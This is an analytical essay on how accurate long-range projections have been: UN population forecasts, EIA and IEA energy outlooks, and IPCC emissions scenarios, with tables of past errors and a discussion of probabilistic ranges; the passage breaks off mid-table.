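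Much of the 1958 projection's accuracy came from this kind of luck. According to Keilman's figures, it overstated the world's yearly birth rate by an average of 0.55 percentage points between 1950 and 1990, and the death rate by 0.70. Population growth is the difference between the two, so the average error in growth was only 0.15 points. Projected growth was also too low until 1975 and too high afterwards, which brought the projected total back towards the actual population.

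An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that a baseline has the causes of population change right. Checking the birth and death rates separately is a stricter test, and the UN's projections did better on it over time. Errors in the birth rate were much smaller in the 1980s projections than in the 1958 projection, though Keilman could check the later ones over only a few years.

### South Korea's missing recovery

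South Korea's total fertility rate was 1.22 children per woman in 2010. *A Targeted Approach to Increasing Fertility* (Kim and Staetsky, 2017) reports a rate of 1.24 for 2015, but by 2019 it had fallen to 0.91. The blog post *Whiff After Whiff* (Do the Math, 2024) plots these outcomes against successive revisions of the UN's projections. The 2010, 2012, 2015 and 2017 revisions projected that fertility would start rising almost at once. The 2019 revision projected a little more decline first, and the 2022 revision also turned out too high.

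South Korea's own statistical office also expected a recovery. The first two projections below come from Asia Business Daily's *South Korea's Low Birthrate and Aging Speed, Overwhelming Among OECD Countries* and the other two from The Japan Times (2023).

| Projection | Year projected | Projected fertility | Actual fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2010, medium | 2022 | 1.37 | 0.78 |
| From 2010, low | 2022 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
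| From 2021 | 2024 | 0.70, then rising | 0.75 |
| From 2023 | 2025 | 0.65 | about 0.80 |

The medium fertility projection from 2010 was 76% too high, and actual fertility was well below the low variant. The UN's rule of subtracting half a child would have given 0.87 children per woman, which is also too high. Lowering the whole projected path doesn't help much if the path rises while actual fertility falls.

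The office's later projections erred in the opposite direction. In 2021 it expected fertility to reach its lowest point in 2024 and then recover. In 2023 it projected that fertility would keep falling through 2025. But fertility reached its low of 0.72 in 2023, and *From ‘Two is Enough’ to ‘Please Have One’* (2026) gives a provisional 0.80 for 2025. The recovery started from about half the level that the office had once projected for 2022.

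*Why has the number of births declined everywhere, all at once?* cites John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who found that UN demographers had predicted 350,000 South Korean births in 2023. There were 230,000, so the prediction was about 50% too high. This error hardly affected the total population, so someone who checked only the total would have missed it. The Korea Economic Institute's *South Korea’s Demographic Trends Continue to Decline* reports that the UN's 2019 revision projected that the population would peak at 51.3 million in 2025. Our World in Data's *South Korea’s population is set to shrink* gives a figure of about 52 million for 2026.

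The statistical office's 2015 projection was also accurate for older people. It put the share of South Koreans aged 65 and over at 17.2% in 2022, and the actual share was 17.4%. The shortfall in births will matter much more later, when there are fewer adults to have children. Our World in Data reports a UN projection of 22 million South Koreans in 2100, even though the UN assumes fertility will recover somewhat.

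South Korea is an extreme case, but the UN made similar mistakes elsewhere. Finland's fertility fell from 1.86 in 2010 to 1.36 in 2019, while successive UN revisions projected a rise. The UN also underestimated the declines in China, India and the United States. Do the Math chose most of its example countries because their fertility had fallen fastest, which makes the UN's record look worse than it is overall. A reader who had studied the countries with the most births commented on the post that fertility in most of them had fallen less than the UN expected.

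The errors partly cancelled out again. In *World population is growing faster than we thought*, O'Sullivan complained that the 2022 revision showed more growth over the previous three years than the UN had anticipated, while headlines reported a lower peak.

### The same change in every country

The high variant adds half a child per woman in every country at once. This is a reasonable way to show how much fertility matters, but it is a poor guide to the uncertainty in the world total.

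Suppose two countries each have a projected population of 100 million, and demographers give each an 80% chance of being within 10 million of that figure. If the errors are fully correlated, both projections are always too high or too low by the same amount, and the 80% range for the combined population is 180 to 220 million. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the range is narrower because one country will often be above its projection while the other is below. It is then 200 ± √(10² + 10²) million, or about 186 to 214 million.

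The difference grows with the number of countries. For 100 countries like these, with a projected total of 10 billion, the range is ±1 billion if the errors are fully correlated and ±100 million if they are independent. Adding or subtracting the same amount everywhere assumes full correlation. The resulting range is either too wide for the world or too narrow for individual countries.

Correlation between the two countries' errors has an even larger effect on the chance of extreme outcomes. Each country has a 10% chance of ending above its range. The chance that both do is 1% if the errors are independent and 10% if they are fully correlated.

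Real errors lie somewhere between the two cases. The National Research Council found an average error of 18% and a bias of 8% in the 1972 forecast of country populations in 2000. If about 150 countries had independent errors of that size and no shared tendency, the bias would rarely exceed 4%. The forecasts for many countries were therefore wrong in the same direction, probably because forecasters had made the same assumption about all of them. But much of the error cancelled out, since the bias was less than half the average error.

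### From variants to probabilities

A probabilistic projection can account for correlation directly, and it gives users a stated probability to plan around. Demographers had been working towards one for decades. In *The Accuracy of Population Projections*, Stoto built ranges from the size of past errors. The UN instead used a statistical model by Adrian Raftery, Leontine Alkema and colleagues, which it first used for fertility in its 2010 revision.

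The model divides the history of fertility into three phases: high fertility, a long decline, and low fertility that fluctuates. During the decline, the expected yearly fall depends on how high fertility still is. It is slow at first, faster in the middle and slow again near the end. The UN estimates this curve for each country with a Bayesian hierarchical model, which combines the country's own history with data from other countries. This helps where a country's own data are thin.

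The UN then simulates thousands of possible fertility paths, each departing randomly from the curve, and does the same for life expectancy. It runs these paths through the cohort-component steps described above. The 80% range extends from the figure that the population falls below in 10% of the runs to the figure that it exceeds in 10%. The medium projection now uses the average of the simulated fertility and life-expectancy paths.

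These ranges are hard to score. In 2012 Raftery and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to data for 1950–1990 and predicting the next twenty years, and reported that it was well calibrated. That result is encouraging, but they designed the model knowing how those twenty years had turned out. The ranges that the UN has published since 2010 can be checked against little more than fifteen years of data. Most of a country's population at the end of so short a period was already alive at the start, so good coverage now would be only weak evidence about the ranges for 2100.

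In 2014, Patrick Gerland, who later led the team behind the UN's 2024 data, co-wrote an article titled "World population stabilization unlikely this century". At about that time, the UN put the chance that population growth would end before 2100 at around 30%. It now puts the chance at 80%, partly because fertility in some of the largest countries, particularly China, has been lower than expected.

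A large revision doesn't prove that the first probability was wrong, since forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. But a well-calibrated forecaster should make large revisions only so often. If they start at 30%, the chance that they ever reach 80% is at most 30/80, or 37.5%. One such revision is therefore unremarkable, though it is a reason not to treat either figure as settled.

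The UN has also lowered its baseline projection. In 2019 it expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing slowly. In 2022 it expected a peak of about 10.4 billion in the mid-2080s. In its latest revision, from 2024, it expects a peak of 10.3 billion, again in the mid-2080s, and a decline to 10.2 billion by 2100. The 2100 figure is about 700 million lower than the UN had projected a decade earlier.

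The 2024 revision was also the first to treat migration probabilistically. The UN uses each country's past swings in migration to widen the projected range, which answers part of Keilman's complaint that the variants covered fertility alone. A simulation can still produce only the kinds of change built into its model. For example, if the model assumes that fertility tends to recover after a deep fall, most simulated paths will show a recovery.

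### Will low fertility recover?

The UN doesn't expect fertility to recover fully. For the 24 countries with fertility below 1.4 births per woman and a population already past its peak, it puts the chance of a return to 2.1 within 30 years at 0.1%. The dispute is about partial recoveries and how far fertility will fall in countries where it is still high.

In *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, Pielke quotes the usual argument that fertility will rebound because progress towards gender equality and better opportunities for young people should make it easier to have children. In the same piece, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde replies that the assumed rebound "does not make a lot of sense", citing South Korea as an example. Demographers at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria, also doubt that fertility will rebound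 as countries develop. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The most developed countries have declining birth rates, endangering their economies* (2026), they think that lasting low fertility can be sustainable and even good for the economy.

The yearly fertility rate drops when women postpone having children, even if they eventually have as many as their mothers did, and rises again once the postponement stops. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, avoid this problem by counting how many children women born in the same period have over their lives. Where this number has fallen low, it has not gone back up. They add that policies to encourage births can have large effects on the yearly rate without changing the lifetime number much. The rise in South Korea's yearly rate since 2023 could therefore be mostly due to a change in when women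 have children.

Lifetime fertility figures are better evidence than the yearly rates, but they arrive late. Demographers can't be sure how many children a woman will have until she is in her forties, so they can learn little from these figures about women who are 25 today.

In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950, separating a worldwide influence on fertility from each country's own trend. They found that 219 of the country trends point downwards and that none is levelling off. They think world fertility is probably already below replacement. This is possible even at about 2.2 children per woman, because the replacement level is higher in countries where more girls die before they can have children.

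Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility to rebound slightly as the postponement of births ends, but not much more without a large change in society. They guess that long-run fertility will be about 1 in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and 1.5 in northern Europe. They also note that children come in whole numbers, so small changes in behaviour can have a large effect. If half of all women had one child fewer, fertility would fall by 0.5, which is the gap between the UN's medium and low variants.

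According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, the paper's model projects that the world's population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, about thirty years earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN's projected peak.

Both sides can run their assumptions through the same cohort-component steps without contradiction. They disagree about whether anything pushes fertility back up once it has fallen far below 2.1. If nothing does, the UN's baseline contains a structural error, and moving fertility up or down by half a child will not correct it. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's model could err in the opposite direction, because it assumes that past declines will continue in societies that have never had fertility this low. Both researchers admit they don't know whether fertility will recover.

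## Energy outlooks in the United States and at the International Energy Agency

Energy agencies vary several assumptions in their scenarios, including economic growth, oil prices and the cost of new technology, whereas the UN's high and low population variants change only fertility. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has done this in its *Annual Energy Outlook* for decades, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. Anyone can now compare their old projections with what happened.

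### How EIA builds an outlook

To produce the baseline, EIA's analysts enter assumptions about economic growth, world oil prices and the law into the National Energy Modeling System, a set of models covering fuel supply, power stations, homes, businesses, factories and transport. The models depend on each other. If gas becomes more expensive, for example, power companies burn less of it, which pushes the price back down. The software therefore repeats its calculations until it finds prices at which supply equals demand.

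The analysts assume that current laws won't change. If a tax credit for wind farms is due to expire in three years, it expires in the baseline, even if Congress has renewed it every time before. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes two regular errors to this rule. Congress extended the credits for wind and solar power several times, so the baseline underestimated renewable energy. New laws have also tended to reduce the energy needed per dollar of economic output, which the baseline usually overestimated.

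Most editions include a high and a low side case for each of four assumptions listed by EIA: economic growth, oil prices, oil and gas supply, and the cost of renewables. The analysts change one assumption and rerun the whole system so that every price and quantity can adjust. Each side case is internally consistent, but it seldom covers the possibility that several assumptions are wrong at once.

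### Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

US energy forecasts made in the 1960s and 1970s often ended in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares them with actual energy use that year. The table gives total US energy use in exajoules (1 exajoule is a billion billion joules).

| Forecast | Made | Energy use in 2000 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium case | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
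| Dupree and West, for the US government | Before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Actual | | 103 | |

Dupree and West assumed that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. Then Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in 1973, a second oil shock followed in 1979, and Americans began to use energy much more efficiently. A government review collected dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, and actual use in 2000 was at the very bottom of their range. Consulting many forecasters would not have helped much, because nearly all of them overestimated energy use.

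Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast helps separate bad assumptions from a bad model. They assumed oil at roughly $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars. Both were close to the actual prices, but their forecast of energy use was 63% too high. Craig and colleagues cite a later analysis in which models of this kind gave the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. Its authors blamed the models' structure, which did not allow technology to improve in response to events. Wrong assumptions about economic growth, another input, may also have contributed.

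The 1963 energy forecast from Resources for the Future, a research institute, was nearly right for 1980, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. Energy use grew faster than forecast in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1970s. By 2000 the errors no longer cancelled out.

The physicist Amory Lovins's scenario came closest to actual total US energy use in 2000. He had set out to show that a low-energy future was feasible, and most of his contemporaries thought his figures implausibly low. But his scenario had no nuclear power, far more renewable energy than the country ended up with, and falling energy use when actual use was rising by 1.7% a year. As with the UN's 1958 population projection, the total was much more accurate than the details behind it.

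Experts at the time could not reliably tell which studies were good. In a survey that Craig and colleagues describe, nearly 200 energy specialists graded the main studies. For analytical quality, Lovins received an E from those who favoured growth and nuclear power and an A− from those who favoured conservation.

More elaborate methods did not clearly help either. A study of electric utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982 found that statistical models of the economy did no better than extending trends and using judgement. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher, used a hand calculator and some of the key assumptions of a multimillion-dollar energy study to reproduce its results almost exactly, so the study's detailed model had added very little to its makers' initial assumptions.

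O'Mahony (2013), in *Integrated scenarios for energy*, reports that the energy scholar Vaclav Smil reviewed long-range point forecasts and, like Craig and colleagues, called their record "dismal". Smil preferred to explore a range of plausible alternatives, and emphasized contingency plans and scenarios that begin with a desired outcome.

Craig and colleagues nevertheless defended long-range forecasting, arguing that a forecast of shortages can be useful even if it turns out wrong, because it can lead people to save energy and so prevent the shortages. This does happen, but it makes a forecast impossible to score, and the same argument would excuse almost any overestimate.

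### EIA's errors by quantity and horizon

*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) compares EIA's baselines from 1982 to 2016 with the outcomes for 18 quantities. The table shows the standard deviation of the errors for eight of these quantities. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are within one standard deviation of the average error. Price errors are very lopsided, because a price can triple but cannot fall by more than 100%, so the table gives them as factors. A factor of 2 covers the range from half to twice the outcome. Horizons are counted from the year before publication.

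| Quantity | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 4% | 5% | 7% |
| Electricity sales | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Total energy use | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| Natural gas consumption | 6% | 10% | 13% |
| Oil production | 9% | 14% | 14% |
| Coal consumption | 6% | 12% | 19% |
| Natural gas price, after inflation | × 1.4 | × 1.8 | × 2.1 |
| Oil price, after inflation | × 1.4 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |

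Total energy use is easier to project than coal or oil use, partly because other fuels often make up for a shortfall in one. Errors in different sectors also offset each other. In a study O'Mahony describes, EIA's average error for total consumption was small, although it overestimated industry's consumption by 5.9% and underestimated transport's by 4.5%. An investor in coal mines or pipelines needs the projections for individual fuels, which are much less reliable.

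EIA revises its outlook almost every year, which improves its projections as the target date approaches. The next table uses EIA's projections of how much electricity power stations would generate from natural gas in 2021.

| Edition | Error for 2021 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | −29% |
| 2016 | −26% |
| 2017 | −24% |
| 2018 | −12% |
| 2019 | −1% |
| 2020 | +4% |
| 2021 | −9% |
| 2022 | −1% |

The 2019 edition was more accurate than even the 2021 edition, so its small error was partly due to luck. A company deciding in 2015 whether to build a gas-fired power station would have relied on a projection that was 29% too low.

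Much of the error in this period came from shale gas. From about 2008, drillers extracted gas from shale far more cheaply than EIA had assumed, and cheap gas displaced coal in power stations. EIA says gas production grew faster than in nearly all its cases. In some years it exceeded even the side case designed to represent abundant oil and gas. Coal use fell faster than in the baseline and most side cases. The side cases for oil supply generally contained the outcome, but even the high one underestimated how quickly production grew.

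EIA's projections for nuclear power and electricity prices were fairly accurate. The price projections were close partly because cheaper-than-expected fuel and renewable energy offset other costs.

Percentage errors can also mislead when a quantity is near zero, because a small absolute error becomes a huge percentage. The United States went from importing natural gas to exporting it, and EIA notes that the average percentage error for net imports rose sharply as imports approached zero.

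### Ranges built from past errors

Kaack and colleagues wanted to know whether EIA's own record was a better guide to uncertainty than its side cases. Their simplest successful method has four steps:

1. Calculate the percentage error of every past baseline figure.
2. Group the errors by how many years ahead each figure was.
3. Find the standard deviation of each group.
4. Centre a normal distribution with that standard deviation on the new baseline figure.

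Suppose EIA projects electricity sales of 4,000 billion kilowatt-hours in five years. The standard deviation at that horizon is 4.4%, and an 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 5.6%, each way, from about 3,790 to 4,240 billion kilowatt-hours. For a projected gas price of $4 in ten years, the same method, applied to the logarithms of the prices, gives an 80% range of about $1.60 to $10, so a company that planned around $4 would be taking a large risk.

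They set their ranges with data up to 2002 and tested them on the editions from 2003 to 2014, except 2009. Their score rewards a forecaster for putting most of the probability close to the outcome. The ranges based on past errors scored significantly better than the side cases for all 18 quantities.

On average, only 14% of outcomes fell between EIA's highest and lowest cases. For comparison, a range of one standard deviation either way should contain about 68%. EIA attaches no probabilities to its side cases, so it had not promised that they would contain any particular share of outcomes. But in 2017 it wrote that it "addresses the uncertainty inherent in energy projections by developing side cases", and readers could easily have taken the range of those cases as a guide to what might happen.

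The ranges are narrow partly because the side cases change only one or a few assumptions at a time. Suppose energy use depends on four independent assumptions, and a change of one standard deviation in any of them moves it by 5%. The combined standard deviation is then √(4 × 5²), or 10%. Side cases that change one assumption at a time by one standard deviation would extend only 5% either way and contain about 38% of outcomes. The published range would be much too narrow even though the analyst had judged the uncertainty in each assumption correctly.

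EIA's coverage was well below 38%, so this can't be the whole explanation. The shale boom suggests another cause, since production sometimes exceeded even the case meant to allow for such a boom. Kaack and colleagues also tested a more generous reading of the side cases, in which the one furthest from the baseline was only one standard deviation away. Their own ranges still did significantly better for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

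The test used eleven editions at short horizons and only five at nine years. Errors in successive editions also tend to be similar, which the significance test did not account for. Past errors are a good guide only if future errors are similar in size. Even so, a small sample alone cannot explain a shortfall from 68% to 14%.

Kaack and colleagues also compared the baseline with a naive forecast that each quantity would stay at its latest value. The naive forecast was more accurate for 10 of the 18 quantities, including electricity sales, which EIA expected to grow but which had levelled off. A straight line through the latest seven years of data significantly beat the baseline for eight quantities, though the researchers chose seven years because it worked best in the test period. The naive forecast was not tuned this way, but the decade suited it unusually well. It would have done badly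 in the 1990s for electricity sales, which grew by more than EIA expected.

Users can't easily correct the baseline by subtracting its past bias. Doing so made the projection worse for 16 of the 18 quantities, because errors that had run in one direction often reversed. For example, EIA overestimated coal prices for many years and then underestimated them.

Surprisingly, many agencies still publish a single line, even though past errors are so informative. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan guesses at the reasons: most users don't know how poor the record is, single figures are more persuasive in an argument, and forecasters may fear that admitting uncertainty would make them look less expert. Morgan, who helped to write the study of EIA's errors and has criticised detailed scenarios with the physicist David Keith, adds that forecasters can give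 a probability to a range of futures but not to a single line.

### Solar power at the International Energy Agency

The IEA's projections of solar power are probably the best-known failure of an energy baseline. In its central scenario from 2010, the agency projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that level in early 2015 and had roughly 2,000 gigawatts in 2024, about eleven times the projection.

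Later editions projected more solar capacity but still underestimated its growth. The central scenario's projection for 2040 was about 2,100 gigawatts in the 2017 edition, 2,500 in the 2018 edition and 3,100 in the 2019 edition. By the end of 2024, the world had nearly as much solar capacity as the 2017 edition projected for 2040. For much of this period, the IEA's central scenario had yearly installations levelling off, but they kept rising, so extending the past growth would have given a more accurate forecast.

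EIA made similar mistakes about China. Morgan shows that successive editions of EIA's international outlook predicted earlier and earlier dates for China to pass the United States in energy use, and China did so even sooner. For most American energy quantities, past bias was a poor guide to the next error, but in these two cases forecasters kept erring in the same direction.

The IEA replies that it does not make forecasts. Its *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* describes several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", and *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) states that the agency has never tried to provide "a single vision of the future". The IEA's central scenario has long assumed the policies that governments have adopted or announced, so, like EIA's baseline, it can be wrong simply because governments change their policies.

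New policies explain part of the gap, but the IEA also publishes scenarios in which governments do whatever is needed to meet a climate goal. *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (Lopez et al., 2025) compared both kinds of scenario with events from 1993 to 2022. In *Hits and Misses* (The Honest Broker, 2025), a commentary on that study, Roger Pielke Jr. points out that actual solar installations far exceeded even the climate-goal scenarios. Those scenarios required stronger policies than governments had adopted, so weak assumptions about policy cannot account for the error.

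The IEA's 2021 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 was much more ambitious, with the world adding 630 gigawatts of solar capacity a year by 2030. *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, by the clean-energy research group RMI, says that the world had roughly reached that rate by 2025. Energy efficiency and access to electricity have fallen behind the scenario.

A scenario can meet a climate goal without using as much solar power as possible, because nuclear power and lower energy demand also cut emissions. But the mix depends partly on cost, so a model that overestimates future solar panel prices will include too few panels.

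The IEA's record is better for some other quantities. The Honest Broker finds that scenarios based on current policy tracked total energy demand well, but not coal. The 2006 to 2008 outlooks projected a huge increase in coal-fired electricity. The IEA had cut that projected increase substantially by 2010, but some emissions pathways that climate researchers used kept similar assumptions. Nuclear power grew more slowly than in every climate-goal scenario since 2010.

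By 2024 the IEA had become far more optimistic about solar power. In its central scenario that year, solar generation quadruples by 2030 and becomes the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*).

Other critics think the agency has gone too far in the opposite direction on oil. *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts*, from the US energy think tank NCEA, includes an analysis by former IEA and EIA officials who argue that the IEA's recent scenarios relied more on governments' promises than on their actions. They welcomed the 2025 edition as a correction. That edition brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which the IEA had dropped some years earlier. The return followed pressure from the United States, which *IEA* (Evans and Nam, 2025) describes. The edition also included a Stated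 Policies Scenario, which adds policies that governments have announced, and a net-zero scenario.

The 2026 edition came out after a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz had disrupted oil and gas supplies. According to Beer's *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (2026), it sets out five possible futures, and demand for fossil fuels falls only slightly in four of them. *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026) is a chapter on one of the five.

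Several scenarios can all share the same mistaken assumption. In 2025 all the IEA's scenarios assumed the same population and economic growth, so if growth turned out much faster than expected, they could all be wrong in the same direction. The EIA's side cases do vary growth, although they usually leave most other assumptions unchanged.

### Forecasting from technology trends

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives, Mealy and Farmer, 2022) instead starts from Wright's law, an observed pattern in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. If the cost falls by 20% per doubling, then after five doublings it is 0.8^5, or 33%, of what it was.

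Farmer and colleagues had earlier tested such rules on about fifty technologies. They forecast costs from a past date using only the data available by then, and recorded the errors. Way and colleagues used errors of this kind to put probabilities on future costs. Kaack and colleagues did much the same for EIA, but started from the agency's baseline instead of a simple trend.

The large models that researchers use to plan for climate change underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. Across 2,905 projections, the average decline was 2.6% a year and none was faster than 6%, but the actual decline was 15%. Over ten years, the average projection leaves the cost at 77% of its starting level and the fastest leaves it at 54% or more, while the real cost fell to about 20%. None of these thousands of variants came close to the outcome, and many included minimum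 costs or limits on growth that solar power soon passed.

Way and colleagues concluded from their own forecasts that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continuing to rely on fossil fuels. It is too early to check that conclusion. Technologies with long cost records may also be unrepresentative, since people stop making the ones that fail to get cheaper. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, so it cannot by itself predict how many solar panels the world will install. Still, forecasters can test it on dozens of technologies before relying on it, which few makers of detailed energy scenarios can do with their methods.

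### Power stations for demand that did not come

Electricity companies have to rely on long-range forecasts because a large power station can take a decade to build. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, extended the past growth of electricity demand to 2000 and assumed that nuclear plants would supply a rising share of it and become cheaper. Craig and colleagues write that this optimism led utilities to subsidise early nuclear orders, often with government help. After the oil shocks, growth in demand fell to a few per cent a year. Nuclear costs did not fall as predicted, and by the 1980s new orders had disappeared.

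A modest error in the growth rate becomes expensive over such a long period. Demand that grows by 7% a year, about the American rate before 1973, nearly doubles in ten years, while demand that grows by 2.5% a year rises by only 28%. A utility that built for 7% growth when demand grew by 2.5% would end up with about 54% more capacity than it needed.

In the 1970s the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the north-western United States, began building five reactors because forecasters expected the region's demand for electricity to keep growing quickly. It completed one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds sold to pay for two of the others. The demand forecast was only part of the cause, because construction costs had also risen enormously.

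California's energy planners avoided some of this by looking at what people used electricity for. By the late 1970s nearly every home in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so few households were left to buy it. The California Energy Commission correctly concluded that demand would grow more slowly. The state adopted efficiency standards, and utilities cancelled many planned power stations.

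California ran short of electricity and had blackouts in 2000 and 2001, even though the commission's forecasts of peak demand had generally been within 5% of the actual figure, and more often too high than too low. A dry winter reduced the hydroelectric power available from the north-west, neighbouring states needed more of their own electricity, and many power stations shut down at the same time. Utilities had to buy power on a volatile daily market that some suppliers could manipulate, while most customers paid fixed prices and had no reason to use less. Craig and colleagues say virtually nobody had expected this combination. Side cases that changed demand, rainfall or plant failures one at a time would probably have missed it too.

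## Emissions scenarios used in climate assessments

Warming in 2100 depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then, so climate researchers can't calculate it from physics alone. Since 1990, economists and energy modellers have supplied emissions scenarios for the IPCC's assessments. Many studies used one of these scenarios, RCP8.5, as their baseline, although its makers had meant it to represent the high end of the range.

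### From storylines to emissions

Modellers build a scenario in stages:

1. Write a storyline, such as one in which countries put up trade barriers and invest little in clean technology.
2. Turn the storyline into figures for each region's population and income.
3. Enter these figures, with assumptions about fuel supplies and the cost of technology, into an integrated assessment model. This links the economy, energy use and land use, and gives the resulting emissions.
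4. Choose one model run to represent the storyline, and adjust it to match recent data.
5. Pass the emissions to climate modellers, who calculate the warming.

Researchers often split emissions into four factors, using an equation called the Kaya identity:

CO2 emissions = population × income per head × energy per dollar of income × CO2 per unit of energy

The last two factors are called energy intensity and carbon intensity. The growth rates of the four factors roughly add up. If population grows by 1% a year and income per head by 2%, while energy intensity falls by 1.5% and carbon intensity by 0.3%, emissions grow by about 1.2% a year and are 2.6 times as high after 80 years. If income per head grows by only 1% a year, they are 1.2 times as high. The factors also affect each other. For example, a slowly growing economy replaces old factories and cars less often, so its energy intensity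 may fall more slowly.

When modellers build these scenarios, they deliberately leave out the damage that warming does to the economy. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) explains that other researchers use the scenarios to estimate this damage, and would count it twice if the scenarios already included it. But the omission makes the most extreme scenarios less coherent than they look. For example, the environmental scientist Matthew Burgess told the science magazine *Eos* in 2020 that in one very high-emissions scenario, income per head exceeds $120,000 in every region by 2100, even though other studies suggest that so much warming would leave large parts of the tropics almost uninhabitable.

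### From IS92 to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The IPCC's first set of scenarios, from 1990, included one labelled "business as usual". Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*, report that the label drew criticism at IPCC meetings and that the panel dropped it from later sets.

The 1992 set, IS92, had six scenarios, none of which assumed climate policies beyond those governments had already adopted. Emissions were about 6 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 1990. In the scenarios, they ranged by 2100 from below 7 billion in the lowest to above 30 billion in the highest. The IPCC advised users to consider all six, but many used a middle one, IS92a, as their standard case.

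The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) followed in 2000. It set out four storylines, which differed in whether the world became more global or more regional, and whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Six modelling teams turned these into 40 scenarios, again without new climate policies, and six of the 40 served as illustrations. Three of the six shared the same storyline for population and income, the fast-growth A1, and differed mainly in energy technology, but their emissions were very different. Pedersen and colleagues class the fossil-fuel version as high, with more than 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon emitted between 1990 and 2100, and the version with a rapid shift to other energy as low, with less than 1,100 billion.

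For the next assessment, researchers outside the IPCC reversed the order of work and began with radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system compared with pre-industrial times. They chose four levels for 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre) and picked an existing scenario that led to each. These Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) let climate modellers start before anyone had written new storylines.

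The storylines came later, as five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). They include SSP1 (a turn to sustainability), SSP3 (regional rivalry) and SSP5 (rapid growth based on fossil fuels). Climate modellers combined the storylines with forcing levels, so SSP5-8.5 is the fifth storyline with the highest forcing level. Van Vuuren and colleagues call the storylines "illustrative" because different ones can lead to nearly the same emissions.

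### The dispute over probabilities

The SRES described all its scenarios as equally sound and deliberately did not say which were more likely. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers have to weigh how bad an outcome would be against how likely it is, and that if experts don't supply probabilities, users who know less will make up their own.

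Reading "equally sound" as "equally likely" still doesn't determine the probabilities, because they depend on how the scenarios are grouped. Suppose that only the fossil-fuel version of A1 leads to more than 4°C of warming. If a user gives the six illustrative scenarios equal weight, the chance of exceeding 4°C is one in six, or 17%. If the user instead gives the four storylines equal weight and divides A1's share equally among its three versions, the chance is one in twelve, or 8%, with the same assumptions about the climate and the economy.

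Two leading SRES authors, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied that scientists usually get probabilities from repeated observations, which don't exist for the social history of the next century. Future emissions also depend on choices that people have yet to make. Analysts can't sample population, income and technology separately, because some combinations, such as no economic growth with rapid technical progress, rarely occur together. They feared that experts' guesses would create false confidence.

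The point about combinations is a reason to model the correlations rather than give up on probabilities. UN demographers later modelled the correlations in fertility between countries. The point about choices is harder to answer, because a government that reads a forecast of high emissions may act to prevent them. But the government still needs to know roughly what will happen if it doesn't act. In *Long Run Projections for Climate Change Scenarios*, Stegman, Pearce and McKibbin (2004) sided with Schneider, complaining that some studies of climate damage relied on the most extreme SRES scenarios without any understanding of how probable these were.

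### Castles and Henderson on income

Ian Castles, a former head of Australia's statistical office, and the economist David Henderson criticised SRES in 2003 for using market exchange rates to compare incomes between countries. Goods and services are usually cheaper in poor countries, so this method makes people there look poorer than they are. If modellers then assume that poor countries will largely catch up with rich ones, they have to project more growth to close the gap. Castles and Henderson concluded that SRES had overestimated economic growth, and therefore emissions.

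Defenders replied that the exchange rate distorts energy intensity too, and that the two distortions largely cancel. In the example below, a poor country that uses 40 gigajoules of energy per person catches up completely with a rich one that uses 160.

| | Market exchange rates | Purchasing power |
|---|---|---|
| Poor country's income per head | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| Rich country's income per head | $40,000 | $40,000 |
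| Growth in poor country's income | × 20 | × 6.7 |
| Poor country's energy per dollar at the start | 20 megajoules | 6.7 megajoules |
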